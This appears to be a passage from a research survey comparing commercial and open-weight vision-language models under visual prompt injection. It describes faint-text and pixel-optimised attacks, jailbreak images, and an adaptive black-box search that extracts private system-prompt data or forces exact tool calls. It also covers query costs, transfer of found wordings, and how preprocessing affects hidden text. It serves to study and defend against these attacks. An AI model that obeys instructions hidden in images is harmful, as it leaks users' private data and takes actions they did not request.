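Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested commercial models. Their surrogates are three versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a caption match. They write the target phrase across the image in very faint letters, then optimise the pixels so that the CLIP models rate the whole image as similar to that phrase and to a picture of it. The faint letters and the pixel changes together stay within the limit of 16.

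They used two tasks with 100 images each. In one, the user asked a science question and the attacker wanted the answer "None of the above"; in the other, the user asked for a caption and the attacker wanted a short recommendation. The table gives success rates by the stricter of their two criteria.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science question | 82% | 58% | 79% | 2% |
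| Caption | 74% | 53% | 81% | 7% |

Ding and colleagues used a language model to score how similar each answer was to the target phrase, and counted a score above 0.3 as a success. This threshold made little difference for the science questions. GPT-4o's average similarity over all answers was 0.82 and the attack's success rate was 82%, so nearly every success must have been a close match. For captions, the average was 0.34 and the success rate was 74%, so successful captions averaged at most 0.46. Many of them probably contained only part of what the attacker wanted.

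Without the faint letters, GPT-4o's caption rate fell from 74% to 54%. The method therefore works partly by showing the model text that people are unlikely to notice, and not only by transferring optimised pixels.

Chen and colleagues tested Ding and colleagues' method and two other transfer attacks on tasks with more serious consequences. The attacker tried to make the model reveal private data from the system prompt or produce an exact tool call, while the user asked an unrelated question about a document. Ding and colleagues' method revealed private data in at most 1% of cases on any model. It produced the tool call most often on Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 10% of cases, and never on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

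The other two attacks scored 0% throughout. One, from earlier work on web agents, optimises images on four CLIP models, and Chen and colleagues ran it without limiting how far the pixels could change. They built the other themselves to test whether low resolution was the problem, since CLIP accepts only small images. It optimises full-sized images on three open vision-language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, two from the Qwen family and one from the InternVL family. It failed on the commercial models and on Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, which are larger relatives of models used to optimise the images.

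These results conflict with Ding and colleagues' figures less than they appear to. The two groups used different images and user requests, the second group tested mostly newer models, and researchers who test a rival's method may not tune it as carefully as its inventors would. The target texts also differ greatly in length. Suppose a transferred image makes the model produce each target token correctly with probability 0.9. The model would then produce a complete three-token phrase 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, but a complete thirty-token tool call only 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a classifier chooses among a fixed set of labels, whereas the number of possible answers from a language model grows exponentially with their length, and small differences between models can spoil an exact string.

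The tests suggest that transferred images can make some commercial models give a short stock answer but rarely make them do anything that requires exact wording. This is still a risk, for instance if the stock answer is a false reply to a medical question. Withholding the weights seems to protect against the more damaging attacks. But open-weight models resisted the same transferred images, so the protection depends on the attacker not having the weights of the particular model under attack. An attacker can get the weights of an open-weight model if they know which model it is and nobody has retrained it.

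### Perturbations that make damaged text readable

Optimised pixels transfer better when they support text already in the image. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, a Cisco study by Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), tested jailbreaks that used pictures of harmful typed requests. They first used a freely available embedding model, which represents images and text as vectors, to measure the distance between each picture and the typed version of its request. Across twelve font sizes, attacks tended to succeed less often when this distance was greater, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 on the four target models.

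They then tried to reduce this distance. They shrank, rotated or blurred the text in the pictures, and used four embedding models to optimise small pixel changes to bring each picture closer to the typed request. The pixel changes could be up to twice as large as those Ding and colleagues allowed. The table shows compliance before and after.

| Damage to the text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
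|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 0% → 16% | 0% → 22% | 78% → 72% | 40% → 54% |
| Very small type (6 pixels) | 0% → 2% | 0% → 2% | 44% → 58% | 54% → 64% |
| Small type (8 pixels) | 0% → 10% | 0% → 8% | 88% → 82% | 68% → 64% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 0% → 8% | 0% → 14% | 86% → 74% | 76% → 64% |
| Heavy blur | 0% → 10% | 0% → 28% | 52% → 72% | 44% → 54% |

Attack success rates rose by an average of 12 points for the two commercial models and 3 for the two open-weight ones. This does not necessarily mean that commercial models are more vulnerable to the method, because the choice of samples explains at least part of the difference. Balakrishnan and Mendapara selected 50 requests that GPT-4o and Claude had obeyed as typed text but not as damaged pictures. The starting rate for these two models was therefore zero and could only rise, and a second attempt with the same unaltered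 pictures might also have produced a few successes.

With very small type, the perturbation cut the number of pictures GPT-4o could not read from 35 of 50 to 10. Once the text was readable, the model refused most of the requests as harmful, so its refusals rose from 10 to 28 and it complied with only one request. Mistral-Large-3 refuses less often, so better reading led more directly to compliance. With heavy blur, its misreadings fell from 20 to 5 and the attack's success rate rose by 20 points.

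The transfer attacks failed at a different task. In the Cisco experiment, the words were already in the picture, and the optimised pixels only had to make them easier to recognise, an effect that can plausibly carry over between vision encoders. A harmless-looking instruction from a third party would not trigger the refusals that stopped GPT-4o from complying, so this kind of perturbation might work better for injections than for jailbreaks, but the experiment did not test that.

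### A black-box attack on six models

If pixel patterns transfer badly, an attacker targeting a commercial model can use readable text instead and revise it based on the model's answers. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues do this with three commercial and three open-weight models under the same conditions.

They took 100 document images, each with a question, from DocVQA, a public collection for testing how well models answer questions about documents. The attacker could add one line of text at the top of the image and change nothing else. There were two scenarios, with 100 cases each:

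- **Private data.** The system prompt contained the profile of an invented person and told the model not to reveal it. The attacker wanted one item, such as a health condition or a financial event, from one of ten such profiles. The attack succeeded if the item appeared anywhere in the answer.
- **Tool calls.** The system prompt described a tool and told the model to use it only if the user's request required it. Each case had its own goal and tool, and only the exact call counted.

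In this attack, Chen and colleagues write out the answer they want, or just its opening words if they don't know the rest, and tell the model to start with that. The model can still answer the user's question afterwards, so the injected instruction competes less directly with the user's than in earlier injections, which describe a task and try to get the model to do it instead of the user's. Supplying only the opening words is useful for extracting private data, because the attacker doesn't know the secret but a model that has begun a sentence about it will often finish the sentence.

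A library of 32 wordings based on earlier successes and an adaptive search strengthen this attack. In each round of the search, Claude Opus 4.6 writes 32 variants of the line and the target model responds to each. Another call to Claude Opus 4.6 scores the responses from 1 to 10, and the best variant becomes the starting point for the next round. The limit of 1,600 queries allows 50 rounds. The scores only guide the search, and a fixed rule determines the final result.

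The table shows tool-call success as Chen and colleagues add each part of the attack. The means and gaps are calculated from their figures for the individual models.

| Model | Plain-language instruction | Wanted answer written out | With library | With adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 6% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% |
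| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 82% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 85% | 96% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 51% | 85% |
| **Commercial mean** | 9% | 14% | 29% | 60% |
| **Open-weight mean** | 8% | 49% | 73% | 94% |
| **Gap (points)** | −1 | +35 | +44 | +34 |

The gap between open-weight and commercial models opens before any adaptive search. Writing out the call the attacker wants raises the open-weight mean by 41 points and the commercial mean by 5. The search then narrows the gap by 10 points, because it helps the attacker most against Claude and GPT-5.5, where the ready-made wordings had failed, while the open-weight models have little room left to get worse.

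In the private-data scenario, the adaptive attack succeeded almost equally often on commercial and open-weight models, with mean success rates of 96% and 94%. Among the commercial models, the rate was 90% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the open-weight models, it was 100% for both Qwen models and 82% for InternVL3.5-38B, the least susceptible model overall in this scenario.

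### Why the gap appears in one test and vanishes in another

With plain-language instructions, the two groups look equal on tool calls, but the private-data results suggest that the attacks failed for different reasons. The same kind of instruction obtained private data from Qwen3-VL-32B in 53% of cases and from Qwen3.6-27B in 11%, but never from any of the three commercial models. Qwen3-VL-32B therefore often obeyed text in an image, yet it made none of the attacker's tool calls until the image spelled out the call, and then it made 41%. It probably scored zero at first because it had trouble turning a description into an exact call. Of the three factors that make up a success rate, the plain-language attack failed at execution on this model and mostly at obedience on Claude. Supplying the exact call made execution easier, which revealed the difference in obedience.

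The private-data test has the opposite problem, because success rates close to 100% hide any gap between open and commercial models. The attacker's goal is easier here, since the secret may appear anywhere in the answer and in any format. The commercial models completely resisted plain-language instructions in this scenario, so they had an advantage against a weak attacker, but 1,600 attempts were enough to remove it. A test with a lower query limit would probably have found a gap here too.

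The tool-call gap may not be an effect of openness. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaves much more like the open-weight models than the other two commercial ones do. After the plain-language stage, its rate is never below InternVL3.5-38B's. Without Gemini, the commercial mean would be 5% when the image spells out the call and 47% after the search, so much of the gap comes from the other two commercial models. Chen and colleagues describe these two as the most secure they tested and note that the other four came out earlier, so age may explain part of the gap.

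Hidden filters in the vendors' pipelines and differences in model size may also contribute. The experiment holds the images, questions, goals and query limits constant, so the comparison between these particular models is unusually well controlled. However, it can't show which of the remaining differences produced the gap.

Small or faint lettering weakened the attack on Claude and GPT-5.5 far more than on Gemini. An attacker who also needed to hide the text from the user would therefore have done worse against Claude and GPT-5.5 than the table indicates.

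### What the search costs

A success rate treats an attack that works at once and one that takes 1,500 queries as equal. The number of rounds gives a better idea of how hard each model was to attack. If s is the success rate and r the mean number of rounds in successful attacks, and every failed attack uses all 50 rounds of 32 queries, then

queries per success = 32 × (s × r + (1 − s) × 50) / s

For Claude Opus 4.7, this gives 32 × (0.47 × 20.2 + 0.53 × 50) / 0.47, or about 2,450 queries. The last column below gives the result for each model Chen and colleagues tested.

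| Model | Median rounds, successful attacks | Mean rounds, successful attacks | Queries per successful tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 20.2 | about 2,450 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 13.1 | about 2,220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 9.5 | about 590 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12 | 10.8 | about 410 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1 | 3.8 | about 120 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 3 | 9.2 | about 580 |

Successful attacks took an average of about 1,750 queries against commercial models and about 370 against open-weight models. Gemini again falls among the open-weight models, with attacks on it taking almost the same number of queries as attacks on InternVL3.5-38B.

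These figures are rough, partly because the researchers added successful wordings to the library while the attacks were running, which gave later attacks a better start than earlier ones. The results for Qwen3.6-27B are also hard to reconcile, since a single fixed wording worked in 78% of cases, yet the median successful search took 12 rounds. Chen and colleagues say the stage-by-stage test with the full library started from different wordings than the original searches did. That may explain some of the discrepancy, but the 12-round figure could well be too high.

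An attacker who wants the same tool call from many users can run the search once and reuse the result. Chen and colleagues put the lines that the search had produced on other documents, with other user questions. The lines still triggered the tool call in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini, about two thirds of the original rates.

Readable text also transfers between models far better than optimised pixels do. Images that Chen and colleagues prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 worked on GPT-5.5 in 20% of cases and on Gemini in 39%, although the search never queried either model. Both rates are a little under half of what a direct search achieved. The surrogate in this test was a commercial model, so the results don't show whether wordings found on an open-weight model transfer equally well. If they do, an attacker could run the whole search on their own hardware and send the commercial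 service only the finished image.

A vendor could also look for accounts that send hundreds of similar images with slightly different instructions, and can slow down or close those accounts. Nobody can do this when the model runs on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker pays only for computing time and can raise the limit of 1,600 queries at will.

The open-weight rates in this experiment come from a black-box attack, so they do not measure how much access to the weights would help an attacker. Access could add little to a success rate of 94%. Its main benefit would be concealment, because the black-box attack puts a visible line of text at the top of the page, while a white-box attack can use pixel changes that a user is unlikely to notice. *Image Hijacks* showed in 2023 that such changes could make LLaVA produce a complete email command. If the same is possible on an open-weight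 model of 2026, its users face a concealed attack that, on Chen and colleagues' evidence, does not transfer to commercial models.

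## Reading the text: when weaker vision protects a model

A model has to read an injected instruction before it can follow it, so poor reading is an unintended defence. If a developer improves a model's reading and changes nothing else, the model will probably follow more injected instructions.

Reading is partly separate from the rest of a model's vision. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) compares the internal activity of five open-weight models on images containing text and on copies without the text. The models have 2 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Qwen3-VL, Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 families. For text in photographs, the difference in activity matters most about halfway through Qwen3-VL's layers and within the first quarter of the layers in the other two families. Removing this difference suppresses reading but can leave other abilities intact, and Qwen3-VL-4B scored up to 6.9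 points higher on counting without it. So a model can be bad at reading an injection and still see the rest of the image well.

### The 2024 test in which commercial models did worse

Kimura and colleagues ran one of the first comparisons of commercial and open-weight models and found the commercial ones more susceptible. They used 500 pictures, each with a set of ordinary questions about its content. For each picture, they drew two of these questions at random as tasks. They gave the model one as the user's request and wrote the other in a white margin above the picture, after a sentence telling the model to drop the earlier request. The attack succeeded if the model did only the attacker's task and did it correctly.

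The percentages they report correspond to the following counts.

| Model | Group | Switched to the attacker's task | Correct among those | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Commercial | 85 of 500 | 79 | 15.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | Commercial | 47 of 500 | 33 | 6.6% |
| InstructBLIP | Open-weight | 22 of 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| BLIP-2 | Open-weight | 17 of 500 | 7 | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Open-weight | 4 of 500 | 3 | 0.6% |

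For GPT-4V, 85/500 × 79/85 = 79/500, or 15.8%. Mean susceptibility is about 10 points lower for open-weight models (1.3%) than for commercial models (11.2%).

An attack counted as successful only if the model answered the attacker's question correctly, and InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 got more than half of theirs wrong. This explains only part of the difference between the commercial and open-weight models, because the commercial ones also switched to the attacker's task 4.6 times as often. Refusals of dangerous requests did not contribute, since the attacker's tasks were harmless, such as naming the colour of an umbrella.

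The counts for the open-weight models are too small to rank them against each other. GPT-4 classified answers by the task they addressed, and if it wrongly reported a switch in 1% of cases, those errors alone would produce five switches, more than LLaVA-1.5's total.

Kimura and colleagues also gave the models the same instructions as typed text. The models switched to the attacker's task more often than when the instructions were in the image. For the open-weight models, this may be because they read text in images poorly. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-4V, which read the injected text accurately but still followed typed instructions more often.

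A simple defence also shows that a model can read the text without obeying it. The researchers tried several system prompts on GPT-4V, and the best one told it to ignore instructions in the image and answer only the user's questions. This cut the attack's success rate from 15.8% to 1.8%. The prompt can hardly have made GPT-4V worse at reading, so the rate must have fallen almost entirely because the model obeyed the text less often.

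### Does reading ability explain the difference?

To test whether reading ability was responsible, Kimura and colleagues measured it separately. They used 500 questions from OCR-VQA, a collection of questions about text in images, choosing ones that required reading 100 to 150 characters. The injected instructions averaged 134 characters, so the two tasks involved similar amounts of text. Across the five models, reading accuracy and attack success had a correlation of 0.861.

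The correlation of 0.861 is high, but it comes from only five models, and its usual 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.99, which includes zero. The models also form two groups, and the correlation largely reflects the difference between them. GPT-4V and Gemini read well and were attacked more successfully, while the other three read worse and the attack mostly failed on them.

Kimura and colleagues point out that GPT-4V and Gemini were also better at following instructions. A model that follows typed instructions more reliably may also do so with instructions written in an image. Reading ability and instruction following rose together in these five models, so the correlation can't separate their effects. Even the reading test mixes the two, because a model that reads the text but answers the question badly gets a low score.

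If the models differed only in how well they read, LLaVA-1.5 would have had to read just one injection for every 21 that GPT-4V read. Small differences in accuracy can produce a large gap because errors add up over a long instruction. If a model must get all 134 characters right, it would read 0.99¹³⁴ ≈ 26% of the instructions perfectly with 99% accuracy per character, but only 0.97¹³⁴ ≈ 1.7% with 97% accuracy, about fifteen times fewer. Models can tolerate some misspelling, so this exaggerates the effect, but a modest weakness in reading could still have protected the open-weight models considerably.

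A comparison within the same models supports this. When Kimura and colleagues removed the sentence telling the model to drop the user's request, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 switched to the attacker's task more often. For GPT-4V and Gemini, including the sentence slightly helped the attack. The researchers suggest that the two weaker models struggled with longer text, so the shorter instruction worked better on them even though it was less forceful.

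### Larger models that obey what smaller ones only read

In Zhu's test with the tiger photograph, the smaller LLaVA models could read the text but did not obey it, which suggests that weak instruction following, rather than weak vision, protected them. A harder instruction, to pretend that the tiger was a cat, worked only on GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Zhu concludes that susceptibility rises with the number of parameters, because larger models follow instructions better. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one photograph and the clearest comparison is within the LLaVA family, whose versions may differ in training as well as size. Still, the result shows that reading a text and obeying it are separate abilities, which the 2024 correlation could not show.

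The main experiment in the same paper varies how legible the text is while keeping the model fixed. Zhu asked LLaVA-Next-72B to identify the breed in 500 photographs of cats and dogs, choosing from four answers, and the attacker wanted a particular wrong one. To keep the injected text faint, Zhu limited the change in any pixel value to 8, 16 or 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. An algorithm placed the text where the background colour was most even.

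Without an attack, the model was wrong 9% of the time, so it would have chosen the attacker's answer in about 3% of cases by chance. With one copy of the text at the most effective size, it chose that answer in 26.6%, 48.6% and 69.4% of cases as the limit rose from 8 to 32. With the smallest text, it did so in only 4.8%, 6.8% and 8.4%. Repeating the text in several places raised the highest rates to 37.6%, 65.4% and 76.6%.

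The model and the request were the same throughout, so the increase probably comes mostly from better reading. This is more direct evidence than a correlation across five different models. It also fits Balakrishnan and colleagues' finding that jailbreak success depended on font size, to an extent that varied by model.

Zhu compared the faint text with images optimised on a smaller LLaVA model that has the same vision encoder. The optimised images produced the attacker's answer in at most 12.6% of cases when the attacker could alter the image after preprocessing, and at most 5.4% when the attacker could alter only the original file. The model was far more vulnerable to the faint text, which it could read, than to these images.

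### Open-weight models have caught up in reading

The open-weight models of 2024 were worse at reading text in images than commercial ones. On *ocrbench v2* (2026), a public leaderboard for this skill, LLaVA-Next-8B scores 41.4 for recognising English text, while GPT-4o scores 58.6. Kimura and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, which is older than LLaVA-Next-8B. LLaVAR, another older relative, scores 13.8.

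That disadvantage has mostly disappeared. In the leaderboard's March 2026 edition, the 13 open-weight models average 64.2 for English recognition and the nine commercial ones average 66.6. Scores differ much more between individual models than between the two groups. The open-weight GLM-4.6V-Flash scores 75.3 and Qwen3.5-9B 72.4, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scores 68.5 and both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 score 57.5. The edition keeps only the best models from the previous round, so the averages describe strong models, not typical ones.

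*PolyOCR-Venus* (2026), which presents a new family of text-reading models, gives more recent scores. It uses a corrected version of the same benchmark, so its scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's. For English recognition, the open-weight GLM-4.6V-Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B score 78.0, 77.2 and 75.2, while the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite score 74.2 and 72.7. InternVL3.5-8B, which is also open-weight, scores only 61.0.

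Scores for Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that Chen and colleagues attacked, show the same pattern. Its developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that it scored 81.2 on CC-OCR, another reading benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.9. This is weaker evidence than an independent test because developers choose which comparisons to publish.

A leaderboard from Nanonets, a company that sells document-reading software, puts commercial models slightly ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 85.9, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score 85.3, and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B scores 81.9. Nanonets ranks one of its own products third. Even here, the gap is about 4 points, far smaller than the gap between GPT-4o and the early LLaVA models.

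In Chen and colleagues' tool-call test, the adaptive attack succeeded in 94% of cases on the open-weight models and 60% on the commercial ones. If reading ability were still the main influence, the two groups should now be about equally susceptible to clear text. Poor reading no longer protects the open-weight models, and something other than reading ability probably makes Claude and GPT-5.5 more resistant to clear text.

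Reading and instruction following no longer always improve together in newer models, so their effects can also be separated. HunyuanOCR, a model specialised in reading text, scores 72.3 for English recognition in *PolyOCR-Venus*, almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. It scores only 19.8 for extracting relationships from a document, compared with 88.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the same injections on both models would better show how much reading alone contributes than another correlation across general-purpose models.

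### Faint text and three commercial models

Reading benchmarks mostly use text meant for people to read, while an attacker may want text that people overlook. Chen and colleagues tested how well their attack works with less noticeable text. In the tool-call scenario, they changed the injected line's contrast, size or position, one at a time. The table shows success rates as the line's contrast with the page falls.

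| Contrast | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 77% |
| Third | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| Fourth | 0% | 13% | 82% |
| Fifth | 0% | 7% | 82% |
| Lowest | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Gemini's rate hardly changed, and with 100 cases per cell, an 8-point difference could easily be chance. So the faintest line was still clear enough for at least one model to read it and copy out an exact tool call. The other two models' rates fell from 47% to zero.

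Letter size had a similar effect. With the smallest letters, 8 pixels high, the attack succeeded in 7% of cases on Claude, 5% on GPT-5.5 and 76% on Gemini. GPT-5.5's rate jumped to 34% at 12 pixels and then rose only slightly, which looks like a legibility threshold. Claude's rate climbed more slowly, to 32% at the largest fixed size and 47% when the line filled the width of the page. Claude may need larger letters than GPT-5.5, or it may give more weight to text that stands out.

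Claude and GPT-5.5 may have failed to read the faint text, or they may have read it but not followed it. Chen and colleagues report no test in which the models had to transcribe the text, so we have to rely on indirect evidence to tell which happened.

Some of that evidence suggests that the two models failed to read the text. Both models' rates fall steadily as contrast drops, as they would if more and more letters became illegible. In the March edition of *ocrbench v2*, their predecessors also score 11 points below Gemini 3 Pro Preview in recognising English text. But the Nanonets scores show almost no difference between the three vendors, and neither leaderboard tests text this faint.

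The position test is harder to explain by reading. If a model obeyed the text equally often wherever it read it, and carried out the call equally well, then

rate in position A ÷ rate in position B = P(reads) in A ÷ P(reads) in B

GPT-5.5 made the attacker's call in 47% of cases when the line was at the top and in none when it was in the centre. By this formula, it would have to be almost unable to read text in the centre of a page, which is implausible for a model that answers questions about whole documents. Claude showed the opposite pattern away from the top, making the call in 18% of cases in the centre and 1% on the left, compared with none and 14% for GPT-5.5. Printed text behind the line may have made it harder to read in some positions, but probably not enough to explain these differences. Position seems to affect whether these models obey, and contrast could too.

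Training might have this effect, since faint writing is a well-known sign of an injection and a developer could have taught a model to distrust it. Or the models may treat a pale line as background and a bold line at the top as a heading that applies to the whole page. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from each other or from poor reading.

A transcription test could help show whether Claude declines to follow the hidden text or fails to read it. Suppose Claude correctly transcribed the faintest line in 90 of 100 cases. Zero successful attacks in 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so Claude would be obeying at most 3% ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3.3% of the lines it could read. Its low rate would then come from declining to follow the text. If it could transcribe none of the lines, the absence of successful attacks would not be evidence about its obedience. Since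 a direct request to transcribe may overstate what a model reads during another task, the 3.3% could be somewhat too low.

The answer affects how long the protection will last. A model that can't read faint text may lose its protection when the developer improves its vision in the next version. Until then, it will also miss faint print on users' receipts and forms. A model that reads the text but doesn't follow it has neither problem. If Chen and colleagues reused lines that their search had found at full contrast, an attacker might also find wordings that work better by searching with faint text from the start.

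They ran these tests only on the three commercial models, so the results can't show how faint text changes the gap between open-weight and commercial models. At the lowest contrast, there was a 77-point difference within the commercial group, more than twice the 34-point gap between the two groups for clear text.

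## Image preprocessing: resizing, tiling and compression

Software alters most images before the vision encoder receives them, which can make text in them illegible. The alterations differ between models and between services. A model may therefore seem to resist an injection when the text was illegible by the time it reached the encoder.

### From the file to the encoder

Software first decodes the file into pixel values and discards the rest. According to OpenAI and to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, their models don't process metadata, so an instruction in a photograph's caption field would not reach them. If the file is an animation, Claude gets only the first frame. The software may then turn the picture upright and convert its format, and it shrinks the picture if it is too large. Finally, it cuts the picture into patches. For Claude, it first adds blank pixels at the right and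 bottom edges so that the patches fit exactly.

Shrinking matters most for small text:

new letter height = old letter height × new image width ÷ old image width

Shrinking a page from 3,000 to 1,000 pixels wide reduces letters 8 pixels high to about 2.7 pixels (8 × 1,000 ÷ 3,000). A capital E needs at least five rows of pixels to show its three bars and two gaps clearly, so at that size it blurs into grey.

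### Published limits

OpenAI and Anthropic limit both the longest side of an image and its number of patches. A patch is 32 pixels a side in OpenAI's newer models and 28 in Claude. Claude models from version 4.7 on accept up to 2,576 pixels on the longest side and 4,784 patches, while older ones accept up to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 patches. The patch limit usually takes effect first. An image of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels would need 108 × 108 = 11,664 patches, so the software shrinks it to 1,932 pixels a side for a recent Claude model, which reduces it to 69 × 69 = 4,761 patches.

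OpenAI's limits vary more. By default, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 keep an image at its original size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and the service rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches. GPT-5.5 allows 10,000 patches and 6,000 pixels per side, and GPT-5.4 allows 2,500 patches and 2,048 pixels per side. GPT-4o follows an older rule based on square tiles, 512 pixels a side. The image has to fit within 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, then its shorter side shrinks to 768 pixels, and OpenAI charges by the number of tiles needed to cover the result.

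The table shows what these rules do, at default settings, to 8-pixel letters on a 3,000 by 3,000 pixel image. It also includes two open-weight models that work on fixed-size squares.

| Model | Group | Side after resizing (pixels) | Letter height (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 | Commercial | 3,000 | 8.0 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | Commercial | 1,932 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Commercial | 1,600 | 4.3 |
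| Older Claude models | Commercial | 1,092 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | Commercial | 768 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 | Open-weight | 896 | 2.4 |
| PaliGemma 2, 224-pixel version | Open-weight | 224 | 0.6 |

The commercial models differ by a factor of four, and the open-weight ones differ at least as much because many of them have no fixed input size. Chen and colleagues note that models from the Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 families accept images of variable resolution. Qwen3-VL would turn this image into about 8,800 visual tokens, according to its published formula, if nobody shrank it first. Whoever runs the model can lower the resolution limit to save memory, so the letters in the image may reach the model at different heights in two tests of the same weights.

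Resizing probably doesn't explain why attacks using small text rarely worked against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A US letter page scanned at 200 dots per inch measures 1,700 by 2,200 pixels. At default settings, GPT-5.5 would receive it unchanged and Claude Opus 4.7 would receive it less than 1% smaller. If the test pages were about this size, the 8-pixel letters reached both models at almost full height, yet the attack succeeded in only 5% and 7% of cases. The cause is then more likely to be in the encoder or the language model.

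### What the vendors leave out

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* includes code that calculates the exact size of the resized image. Developers need this size because Claude gives the position of a button or a table in pixels of the resized image. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies in its guides which resampling filter it uses (the rule that combines several old pixels into one new one) or whether it compresses images again. OpenAI describes tiles as a way to calculate the price but doesn't say whether the encoder processes each one separately.

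The documented limits also change while a model keeps its name. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Images and vision* listed a limit of 1,536 patches for GPT-5.2 at high detail, and the current version lists 6,144. For the image in the table, letter height would rise from 3.3 to 5.5 pixels. OpenAI may have changed the service or only corrected the guide. If it changed the service, a researcher who repeated an old test would get a different result from the same model.

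An attacker who optimises individual pixels needs to know how the model's images are prepared, since a different resizing filter can undo the work. Open-weight models include this information in the download. NVIDIA's attack on PaliGemma 2 loads both the model and its processor, the code that prepares images, so the attacker can test the whole process in advance. Even then, the result may be fragile. NVIDIA found that an optimised square patch stuck onto the picture worked only if its placement was accurate to the pixel. The usual remedy is to move, rotate and brighten the image at random during optimisation, so that the patch works under many conditions. An attacker who doesn't know the resizing filter could vary it in the same way, though this would make the search harder.

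### What happens to a message in the lowest bits

Overwriting the lowest bit of a pixel value changes the value by at most 1, or 0.4% of the 0–255 range. If the message looks random, half of the values stay the same, a quarter rise by 1 and a quarter fall by 1. The standard deviation of the change is √(1/2) ≈ 0.71.

Suppose software shrinks the image from 3,000 to 1,000 pixels a side by plain averaging. Each new value is the average of nine old ones, so the message's effect on it falls to about 0.71 ÷ √9 ≈ 0.24. After rounding to a whole number, roughly four in five new values are the same as they would have been without the message, and one rounded average is not enough to recover nine separate bits.

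JPEG compression is about as destructive. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The message shifts each strength by around 0.71, while the steps are often 10 or more, so most of the rounded values don't change.

An uncompressed image sent to GPT-6 Astra at its original size might arrive with every bit of the hidden message intact, but the model would still have to decode them. The message uses even pixel values such as 142 for 0 and odd values such as 143 for 1, and an encoder treats 142 and 143 as almost the same brightness. Developers train encoders on photographs, charts and documents, where the lowest bit is mostly noise, and nothing in that training rewards telling even values from odd ones. NVIDIA's attack needs no decoding because the attacker chooses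 the pixel changes for their effect on the model's own scores.

### A study that reports the opposite

Pathade (2025), in *Invisible Injections*, claims that vision-language models do extract and obey such messages, and that open-weight models do so about twice as often. The study hides prompts in ordinary images in three ways. The first overwrites between one and three of the lowest bits, the second alters the wave patterns that JPEG uses, and the third has a neural network learn how to hide the message. The reported success rates are:

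| Model | Group | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Commercial | 14.8% |
| GPT-4V | Commercial | 16.2% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | Commercial | 18.3% |
| BLIP-2 | Open-weight | 28.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Open-weight | 31.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Open-weight | 34.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Open-weight | 36.8% |

Mean susceptibility is 32.8% for the four open-weight models and 16.4% for the three commercial ones, a gap of about 16 points. Every open-weight model scores higher than every commercial one, a result that occurs in 1 of the 35 possible ways to assign the labels by chance. On its face, this is one of the clearest separations of the two groups in the literature.

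But Pathade lists eight models and gives rates for only seven, omitting the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. If the overall rate of 24.3% is a plain average of all eight, the missing rate would be about 14%, lower than that of any commercial model, and the open and commercial models would no longer be cleanly separated. This is only a possibility, since the overall rate may be weighted differently.

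Pathade attributes the difference to better safety measures in commercial models, but the experiment doesn't vary those measures, so it can't confirm this. A breakdown by model and type of prompt would have helped, because safety training should mainly block the 40 prompts (out of 200) that try to bypass safety rules. Pathade also cites Kimura and colleagues' 15.8% attack success rate for GPT-4V as agreeing with the new result. But that test used visible text, and the open-weight models resisted the attack far better than GPT-4V.

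Unequal access to the models could also have produced a gap. Pathade says the neural method trains against features of the target model. An attacker can do this with LLaVA, but for GPT-4V they would have to train on another model and hope that the image transfers.

The larger problem is that the described method gives the models no way to read the message:

- A secret key determines which pixels hold the bits and in what order, and the target model doesn't have the key.
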